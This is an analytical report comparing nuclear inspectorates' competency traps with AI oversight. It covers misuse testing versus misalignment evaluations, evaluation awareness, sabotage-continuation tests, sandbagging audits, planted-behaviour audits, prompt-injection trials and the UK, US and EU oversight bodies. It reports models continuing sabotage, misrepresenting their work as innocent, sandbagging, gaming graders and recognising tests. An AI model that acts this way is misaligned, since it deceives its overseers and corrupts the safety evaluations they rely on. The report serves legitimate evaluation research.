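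In South Africa the inspectors had fewer obstacles, and their old skill in accounting for nuclear material was useful. In 1991 the IAEA's member states asked it to verify that the country's declaration was complete, and it sent a team of senior safeguards inspectors. They investigated a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden beneath a concrete pad for repairing vehicles. Their questions and discrepancies in the accounts contributed to South Africa's decision to disclose its former weapons programme in 1993. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, judges that verifying the nuclear material was complicated but well within the ability of the IAEA's accountancy staff. The IAEA added weapon experts to the team to examine the weapons programme.

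These inspectors had spent years on accounting, yet they could look for undeclared activity once they had the instructions and access they needed. This is evidence against the idea that their skill at accounting had kept them from doing so. Long practice with accounts may even have helped them recognize one that did not make sense.

Shared beliefs could still have narrowed what the IAEA looked for. Findlay (2021), in *Transforming IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Culture*, examines whether organizational culture contributed to the failure in Iraq, alongside political, institutional and technical causes. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, his longer study shows that culture did contribute. A culture can include the belief that an inspector's job is to check declared material, and people can hold that belief whether or not they are good at checking. The belief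 is therefore an alternative explanation to the competency trap, as well as a possible result of one.

To show that accumulated skill with a familiar method kept out a better one, we would need to find an agency that was free to use the better method and could afford it. Its records would have to show that staff tried the method or estimated its results, and gave it up because it did worse than the familiar one. Later experience would have to show that it did better once people had practised it. Neither the NRC nor the IAEA is known to have rejected a method in this way. The IAEA first used swipe samples in Iraq after the war, so it had not abandoned them in the 1980s after a disappointing trial.

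Comparing several offices would be more convincing. Suppose ten regional inspectorates have the same powers, budgets and instructions, but some have used the old method for much longer. If the most practised ones are the slowest to take up the new method, even after someone has explained the danger to all ten, skill is a likely cause. If all ten switch soon after the law changes, the mandate probably held them back. A researcher would also have to check that the most practised offices did not also have the oldest managers or the closest ties to industry.

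### Beyond two cases

Most systematic research on exploration and exploitation concerns firms, and studies of public bodies often rely on managers' accounts of their own organizations. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) is more useful here because it uses recorded results from rocket launches, many of them run by governments. Madsen and Desai compared how organizations' past successes and failures affected the outcome of later launches. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

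The study measures improvement rather than exploration, and a launch team knows within minutes whether its rocket has failed. Still, its result suggests that an inspectorate with few visible failures lacks the kind of experience that organizations learn most from. Both nuclear bodies changed a great deal soon after a public failure. This fits the theory that poor results lead organizations to search for alternatives, but the same changes could occur if an agency already knew what to do and lacked political support until something went wrong.

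Researchers studied the NRC and the IAEA, like Smith Corona, because they had failed, so these cases cannot show how often skilled inspectorates get stuck. An investigator who knows the outcome can easily pick out the warnings that turned out to be right, but both bodies must have received many others that came to nothing. Skill alone does not explain either failure. Still, the two cases show that an inspectorate can perform its main routine well for years while a serious danger develops outside that routine, sometimes in the next building.

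## How does testing for misuse differ from looking for misalignment?

Testing for misuse mostly measures what an AI model can do. Misalignment depends on what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, which researchers call its propensity. A *propensity evaluation* gives a model a chance to misbehave without telling it to, and counts how often the model does so.

A model's ability and its propensity to misbehave can vary separately. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how often models use tools that they should not, found little connection between the two. In standard tests, OpenAI's o3 misbehaved 2.2 per cent of the time and its o4-mini 7.8 per cent, but rates rose as high as 59.3 per cent when the tests put models under pressure.

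Researchers have had more practice measuring abilities than propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that most evaluation has focused on abilities and that the field still lacks a proper formal model of propensities.

| | Testing for misuse | Looking for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What could a person do with the model, and how easily could they get round its safeguards? | What does the model tend to do when nobody asks for harm? |
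| Adversary | A person, such as a criminal or a spy | Possibly the model itself, possibly nobody |
| Finding | A completed attack or a working bypass | A pattern of behaviour, plus a judgement about its cause |
| Time until the tester knows whether the finding is right | Often minutes or hours | Perhaps months of real use, perhaps never |
| Special skills | Knowledge of computer security, biology or another field in which people could do harm | Study of how training shapes a model, and of the model's internal workings |

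A misuse tester plays a familiar kind of adversary. Misalignment may involve no adversary, because training can give a model a bad habit by accident. If there is one, it is the model being tested, which takes part in every trial.

The most important difference for the theory of competency traps is how long it takes to learn whether a finding is right. Misuse testers, like the staff of the invented inspection office, can usually see their results improve with practice. Someone who looks for misalignment may never find out about the faults they missed.

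### A simulated break-in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. Testers give a model access to the network, tell it to attack, and count the steps it completes.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, made by the US developer Anthropic, completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had finished. The institute later reported that a newer version finished in six of ten attempts.

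The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Testers still have to judge what the result means for real networks, but they can agree that the model took over the simulated one without interpreting its motives.

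Tests of safeguards give similarly clear findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model, describes an automated attacker that hid malicious instructions in material the model would read while writing code. The attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Only about 45 of the 8,000 tries (0.56 per cent) worked, but at least one worked in 13 of the scenarios. When Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects incoming material before the model acts on it, attacks worked in only four scenarios. A developer can examine each successful attack and test whether a repair stops it.

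### A test of sabotage

The same card reproduces AISI's report on a propensity evaluation of Opus 5. The institute wanted to know whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it as a research assistant.

Testers gave the model tasks like those done inside an AI company. In one version, the model started from scratch and nobody prompted it to misbehave. In another, it was given a partial record in which it appeared to have begun undermining the research, and the testers watched whether it would continue. They turned off the external filters that would normally block some responses, so that the results reflected the model alone. They also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

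Opus 5 did not sabotage any research when it started from scratch. When it took over from a record of earlier sabotage, it actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples (about 0.1 per cent), compared with 13.6 per cent for an earlier model, Mythos 5. The testers also found a discrepancy between Opus 5's written reasoning and its actions in 1.6 per cent of cases, compared with 15.6 per cent for Mythos 5.

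AISI reported these results without declaring the model safe. It could not be confident that the model would behave as well in real use as it did in the test, because every model it tested could tell the tests from real use when asked. The test also covered only one kind of misbehaviour, in a limited range of scenarios. The main doubt about the simulated break-in was whether the network resembled a real one. The sabotage test raised a further doubt about whether the model was behaving as it normally would.

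### How many clean trials are enough?

One successful break-in proves that a break-in is possible. No number of clean trials can prove that a model never misbehaves, but a large number can limit how often it might. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

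(1 − p)^n = 0.05

To rule out a misbehaviour rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no misbehaviour. The number of clean trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so 1,000 rule out rates above about 0.3 per cent, and 100 rule out only those above about 3 per cent. If the model misbehaves once during the test, the tester needs about 47,400 trials to support the same limit of 1 in 10,000. By the same reasoning, AISI's two cases in 1,482 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per cent.

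A model that misbehaved in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and handled a million tasks a day would misbehave about a hundred times a day. Real misbehaviour can be about this rare. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored. A test with 1,482 trials would have an 86 per cent chance of missing behaviour that occurred once in 10,000 trials, though the comparison is rough because a response is not the same as a complete test scenario.

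Independent trials are also harder to get than the formula suggests. A tester could reach 30,000 by running each of 100 scenarios 300 times, but runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. If the correlation between them is 0.1, a standard correction gives

30,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.1) = 971

so the tests are worth only about 970 independent trials, and rule out only rates above about 0.3 per cent. To do better, the tester needs more kinds of situation, and somebody has to think of them.

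The same arithmetic applies when misuse testers want to show that nobody can get round a safeguard, and a clear act of sabotage would prove a flaw as surely as a break-in does. But misuse testers can usefully report the flaws they find, while people looking for misalignment will often find nothing and then have to explain how much that result shows.

Even when a propensity evaluation finds misbehaviour, it can be unclear what the result means. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has recognised that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. It might never behave that way in real use.

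### Does a model behave in tests as it does in use?

The 30,000 clean trials support an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves in use only if it behaves the same way in use as in testing. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every trial and still misbehave often in use. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported that this awareness had grown during a part of o3's training that aimed to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a follow-up by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, reports that when researchers tested the model's alignment, the share of cases in which its reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2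 to 20.6 per cent over the course of this training, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero when they tested its abilities.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, reported that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding this awareness reduced it. If a model is more suspicious in tests than in use, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

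In a follow-up, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied "metagaming", a broader category that includes any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model from outside the scenario. Metagaming increased in tests of ability as well as tests of alignment, but more of it did not always bring better behaviour. In one test, the model filled in a private survey and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers, which it could falsify. As training went on, the model reasoned more about oversight, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it had started.

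In another test, a model had to record readings that exceeded a permitted limit, but could falsify them. Between the end of capability training and the release of o3, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent and metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the improvement was genuine or the model had learned not to write such reasoning down.

That uncertainty makes later figures hard to interpret. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models. It also reported that Mythos 5, released the same month, had significant awareness of tests that it did not always put into words. Opus 5 then mentioned tests less often than either, and Anthropic did not know why. Forkast, a trade news site, reported a similar fall for OpenAI's models. It said Apollo had found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned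 alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. A lower figure could mean that the model noticed fewer tests, or that it noticed them without saying so.

Asking models directly avoids part of this problem. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each developer's family of closed models, the newest did best.

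AISI's work on Opus 5 shows that the two measures can differ widely. The institute had used new methods to make its scenarios more realistic, and when unprompted, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8 per cent of cases. But when the testers showed it pairs of real data and synthetic reproductions and asked it to tell them apart, it did so with 95 per cent accuracy.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, let alone act on it. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, though this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Their measurements also depended on details that earlier researchers had overlooked. A set of questions that worked well for one model could underestimate another's score by up to 0.08. Which model had produced a record of real use explained 11.25 per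 cent of the variation in how test-like these records seemed, and could change the ranking.

There is good evidence that models can often recognise tests, and some evidence that doing so changes their behaviour. Nobody can yet say how large the effect is for a particular model in ordinary use. A tester can therefore collect 30,000 clean trials and still not know whether the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies outside the tests.

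### Looking behind the behaviour

Behaviour in tests may be misleading, and so may a model's answers about what it would do. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that models' stated preferences often differ from how they act, as people's do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluators need *white-box* methods, which examine a model's internal workings, because evaluation awareness increasingly affects *black-box* tests, which observe only what goes in and what comes out.

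One white-box approach is interpretability, the study of how a model's internal numerical activity relates to its behavior. Anthropic used it on Mythos 5 and concluded that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it internally represented them as transgressive. This helps distinguish a mistake from disregard for the rules, a difference that may not be visible in the action alone. In Opus 5, white-box methods detected cases where the model took account of a grader without mentioning it.

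Evaluators can also study the training that produced a model, though outside testers who have only the finished model cannot. For Opus 5, Anthropic automatically screened 15 per cent of the records from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also summarized more than a million records and found a surprising number in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning.

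These methods also have weaknesses. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, points out that the AI systems used to grade the model came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It argues that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. An organization in March's simulation had a similar problem once its members had all learned the same beliefs.

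### Audits with a known answer

When a model is in real use, auditors have no list of its hidden faults to check their findings against. Researchers get round this by planting a fault themselves, then asking other people or AI systems to find it. In such an *alignment audit*, the auditors can learn quickly and reliably whether they were right, which usually isn't possible in work on misalignment.

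*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability during a test. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two of the models did worse on certain tests than they could unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag. The red team also gave some of the five models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A "blue team" of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

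In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. It then classified two correctly, still slightly fewer than coin tosses would on average.

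The extra training did restore the sandbagging models' full performance, even with a single correct example of a test question. But it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend the method for removing sandbagging in the short term but consider it less reliable for detection.

The exercise used too few models, and only one blue team, to show how often auditors would fail in general. The red team trained the models specifically to deceive investigators. They might therefore be harder to catch than a model that learned to deceive by accident, or they might be easier to catch than one that reasons about its situation and adapts. The innocent models are the most instructive part of the design because they caused most of the blue team's errors. An oversight body that accused three innocent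 models in order to catch one bad one would soon lose developers' trust.

A successor, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), uses many more models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it, which made 56 models. Another AI system, the investigator, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A separate model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated the process 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

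The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by using a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text. Interpretability tools helped with some of the easier models, but no white-box tool did as well as the best black-box ones. One white-box tool, which adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

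Some tools produced useful evidence in separate trials but did not help the investigator, which was a piece of software. It used them too little, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from the evidence. A result from software is only suggestive about people, but it fits the theory that a better tool is not enough without skill in using it.

Every model in Sheshadri and colleagues' study had a planted behaviour, and the investigator knew there was one to find. The 58 per cent figure therefore doesn't count the kind of errors that defeated the blue team, and allowing ten guesses per run made success easier. Results also varied with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found up to 86.6 per cent of behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions, but did much worse with models that had learned from demonstrations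 and resisted confession more strongly. Auditors who practise on planted faults may become good at finding the traces that planting leaves, and nobody yet knows how closely those traces resemble the ones left by naturally occurring misalignment.

### Which skills carry over?

Misuse testers would not have to start from nothing. Several of their skills are useful for looking for misalignment, though each needs some adjustment.

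| Skill | What carries over | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out a model's abilities | Prompts, tools and extra training that reveal what it can do | Pushing a model towards an act spoils a test of what it does unasked |
| Building test environments | Simulated networks, files and users | The simulation should not look like a test |
| Reading logs | Patience with long records of what a model did | The written reasoning may leave out what influenced the behaviour |
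| Statistics | Sampling, margins of error and comparisons between models | The task shifts from estimating a success rate to limiting a rare event |

The two audits support this list. In the sandbagging exercise, the most effective detection method was one for drawing out abilities. In *AuditBench*, the best tools tried many unusual prompts, which people who look for ways around safeguards already do. Similarly, the IAEA's accounting staff in South Africa found their old skills useful when they began to look for undeclared material.

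Knowledge of a particular kind of attack transfers less well. Someone who knows how criminals break into networks, or which steps in making a pathogen are hardest, has no special advantage in judging why a model disobeyed an instruction. Misuse work also gives little practice in interpretability or in studying how training produces a habit. It doesn't usually require testers to rule out innocent explanations, because a completed attack is enough to show a flaw. The blue team, by contrast, repeatedly mistook harmless oddities for deception.

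The more the skills for the two tasks overlap, the less likely a competency trap is. In the invented inspection office, routine A yielded about 55 faults on its next use, while routine B yielded 30 with no practice. If skills from A were worth three earlier uses of B, B would yield 64 from the start and there would be no trap. If they were worth only one, B would yield 44 and the office would still be tempted to stay with A. None of these studies measured how much practice in misuse testing helps someone who starts looking for misalignment.

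### Is the line that clear?

There is a good case against separating the two kinds of work so sharply. A model that can take over a company network is more dangerous than one that cannot, whether a criminal directs it or it goes wrong by itself, so the simulated break-in provides evidence about both risks. Sandbagging also matters to both kinds of work, because it may lead a misuse tester to underestimate a model's abilities and approve safeguards that are too weak.

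In practice, developers combine testing for misuse with looking for misalignment. Anthropic's alignment audit of Opus 5 includes scores for helping with fraud, biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the company lists the model's reluctance to cooperate with misuse among its main findings on alignment. This makes sense if a well-aligned model should refuse harmful requests, but it means a good alignment score may partly reflect how well the model resists misuse.

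Misalignment can also turn up in ordinary tests of ability. One example is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Li and colleagues note that models can cheat by exploiting their knowledge that a task is a test, and cite Anthropic's account of how Claude Opus 4.6 behaved on BrowseComp, an ordinary test of web browsing. That behaviour appeared without a specially designed propensity evaluation. An organization that runs thousands of misuse tests may therefore already have evidence of misalignment in its logs.

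These objections show that testing for misuse and looking for misalignment share material and often start from the same experiment. They give weaker support to the idea that skill in one is enough for the other. Evidence that a model lacks an ability can rule out both kinds of harm, but a model that completes the simulated attack has shown that it has the ability. The risk then depends on the safeguards and on what the model tends to do, which need separate tests.

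Evidence in a log is also easy to miss. OpenAI found that as training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading or monitoring it. Researchers noticed this only through extensive manual review. A tester who recorded only whether the model completed its task would have had no reason to read the logs that closely.

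## What can today's AI oversight bodies do?

Public bodies that examine AI models are better at measuring what a model can do than at finding out what it tends to do. As of late 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute studies both. Its US counterpart concentrates on abilities that threaten national security, and the EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. None of them licenses models as the NRC licenses reactors. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes that governments have mostly not built review systems for AI like those they have for medicines and cars.

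### The UK institute

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. eWeek reports that its stated goal was to explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely". In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement, published in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), emphasized national security and crime prevention. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work wouldn't change.

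Kyle seems to have been right about misalignment. The AI Security Institute still lists alignment among its research areas. It also lists control, the study of how to oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned. The other areas are cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomy, influence on people and the resilience of society.

In July 2026 the UK government broke up the department that housed the institute and, according to *Machinery of Government changes*, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. A page from before the move lists a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The institute also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind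 and the University of Oxford. A general lack of money or technical talent would therefore be a weak explanation if the institute failed to learn a new kind of test.

Access to models is less secure. Companies let the institute test models before release under voluntary agreements, and Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes that the institute's findings are not binding. In September 2026 the institute published a letter saying that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

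The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to models more widely. Still, Britain has no major AI developer of its own, and the institute's testers cannot practise on models they can't access.

### The US centre

The US body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new wording comes from an executive order, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence"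 instead of "artificial intelligence".

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may endanger national security. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". An inspector with these instructions has good reason to prefer evidence of a completed attack to a doubtful sign of bad intentions.

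The mandate does include searching the systems of adversary countries for backdoors, which are concealed triggers that change how a system behaves, and for "other covert, malicious behavior". Finding a backdoor is similar to finding the password-locked models in the sandbagging exercise, so the centre could learn something about auditing for misalignment from this work. But a person has usually planted the backdoor, and the mandate doesn't include the same search of American models.

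A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: adoption of AI in the United States, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Misalignment could come under secure deployment, but the list doesn't name it.

The centre has been gaining access to models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release. The centre's published assessments that year include those of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It also worked with the UK institute to assess the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The centre has discussed models that cheat in evaluations on its research blog, so its staff have at least seen one form of misalignment in ordinary testing.

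### Europe and the independent evaluators

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the Office does not have to rely entirely on a developer's goodwill.

Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. For the most capable models, the code requires developers always to assess four risks. Three are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The fourth is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code lists misalignment as a possible source. A signatory therefore can't meet the code with misuse tests alone, and the Office needs staff who can tell whether a developer's evidence about loss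 of control is sound. The IAEA's experience in Iraq is a reason not to assume that a body with the power to look will do so.

Independent evaluators include Apollo Research and METR, a research non-profit best known for measuring how long a task AI models can complete unaided. METR also compares companies' safety policies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one. The policies it studied use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself without human help. A company with such a policy has to know when a model crosses a threshold, which creates steady demand for capability tests.

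### A mature skill

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber testing shows what several years of practice can achieve. It began in 2023 with questions in a chat window. Testers then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text, and later to simulated networks such as The Last Ones. The institute reports that no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such challenges 73 per cent of the time.

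The institute has a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. The results for the two networks are as follows.

| Model | Took over The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 3 of 10 | No |

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers, so the testers declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six about 18 per cent of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it was better.

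To measure progress over time, the institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its smaller cyber tasks. It then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, which it calls a time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every T months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H(0) · 2^(t/T)

In November 2025 the institute estimated the doubling time, T, at 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

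To check how much the estimate depended on any one model, the testers left out each in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. They also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate results on software tasks. The agreement is reassuring, but the two sets of tasks need related skills, and the institute had timed human experts on only just over a third of its own tasks.

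By May 2026 the test had become too easy for the newest models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though the testers limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). They had allowed up to 100 million on the simulated networks. Without the 2.5 million limit, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a time horizon. The institute is now building harder networks, including some with active defenders.

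Government can use findings like these quickly. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses on protecting themselves. The institute can also tell policymakers how soon a dangerous ability may spread. In July 2026 it found that two open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

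The institute has built up similar experience in other kinds of misuse testing. On its question sets, human experts score 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology, and the best models have far surpassed them in biology. Its testers also look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get round a model's safety rules. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

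### Learning to test for sabotage

The institute's work on misalignment is newer. In November 2025 it described tests for misalignment as "still nascent" and the scientific problem as significantly harder than measuring abilities. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers an early round of tests on three Anthropic models, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also covers OpenAI's GPT-5. In these tests, as in the later test of Opus 5, the model worked as a research assistant and had a chance to sabotage safety research.

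The testers found no sabotage by the Anthropic models. They also investigated whether a model might recognize a test from its surroundings, such as unrealistic files and tools, or from the task itself. To separate the two, they took tasks from their own everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and ran them in the simulated environment. The models couldn't reliably distinguish the results from the original records, so the surroundings were now fairly convincing. But when asked, the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios. The remaining problem was mostly the tasks, and knowing this is much more useful than knowing only that models notice tests.

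Two of the models often refused to do the safety research. Refusals make a finding of no sabotage less informative, because a model that refuses the work has no chance to sabotage it. In the next round, published in April 2026, the two newest models almost never refused.

That round used 297 scenarios and again found no unprompted sabotage. AI graders flagged a few cases, but people who read the records found the graders were wrong. The testers also added the continuation test that they later used on Opus 5. In this round, the test used records of sabotage that another model had written. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7.

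In 65 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage and the earlier record contained reasoning about it, the model presented its work as more innocent than its reasoning showed. The figure was between 5 and 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that the institute does not know why. It also cautions that models in real use may seldom inherit half-finished sabotage, though this could happen where several models share a project.

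The institute therefore improved its sabotage tests considerably in about five months. It made the test environments more realistic, added a new kind of test and found differences between models that the first round could not have shown. It did not learn whether its clean results were right, because the models may have recognized the scenarios as tests. Souly and colleagues also noted that their method might miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident of success. Developers have the same difficulty despite their fuller access. Anthropic says its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found in real incidents.

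Outside researchers may find better methods. Through the Alignment Project, a coalition of funders, the institute supports 60 research projects. Total funding, part of which comes from partners, reached £27 million in February 2026, equal to about 40 per cent of the institute's annual budget. Misalignment therefore has a substantial place in British public spending on AI safety. But the grants mainly fund research by other people, and the institute's own testers gain practice only if they take up the results.

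### Counting the published tests

The institute's list of posts roughly shows how it divides its published work. The table covers posts from January 2025 to October 2026 whose title or summary describes a planned test of AI models or of the systems that monitor them. Each post counts once, under its main subject. The count excludes posts about software tools, statistical methods, partnerships, policy papers, incident reports and summaries of earlier tests.

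| Main subject | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks and cybercrime | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Safeguards and attacks on models | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Autonomy, such as copying itself or escaping a sandbox | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Misalignment, including cheating and sandbagging | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Control, meaning monitors for sabotage | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other, such as persuasion | 2 | 3 | 5 |
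| All | 7 | 21 | 28 |

The institute has not ignored misalignment. It is the second-largest subject, behind cyber, and the two are level if the two control posts are counted as misalignment.

Some of the classifications are debatable. One biology post tests a safeguard, so it could go in the safeguards row instead. AISI also published two posts in 2026 about agents that took unauthorized action during its cyber testing, and counting them would raise the misalignment total from six to eight. The institute's own labels can't be used to decide these cases, because "Red Team" covers jailbreaks, cheating and sabotage.

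Published posts are also a poor measure of effort. The table has no cyber posts for 2025, yet the institute tested cyber abilities throughout that year and summarized the results in December. Raconteur reported that the institute had evaluated 22 anonymized models but published detailed evaluations of only two. The trade association techUK (2024) had explained that the government would keep detailed results and methods private to stop anyone from manipulating the tests. A post may represent a week's work or a year's, so the table cannot show how many people work on each subject or how good they are at it.

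### What will auditors have to judge?

In September 2026, US technology executives agreed with the White House to work with independent auditors. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors will assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. The companies also promised to try to prevent their systems from breaking into other systems "in unintended ways". The accord is voluntary, but it mainly addresses misalignment.

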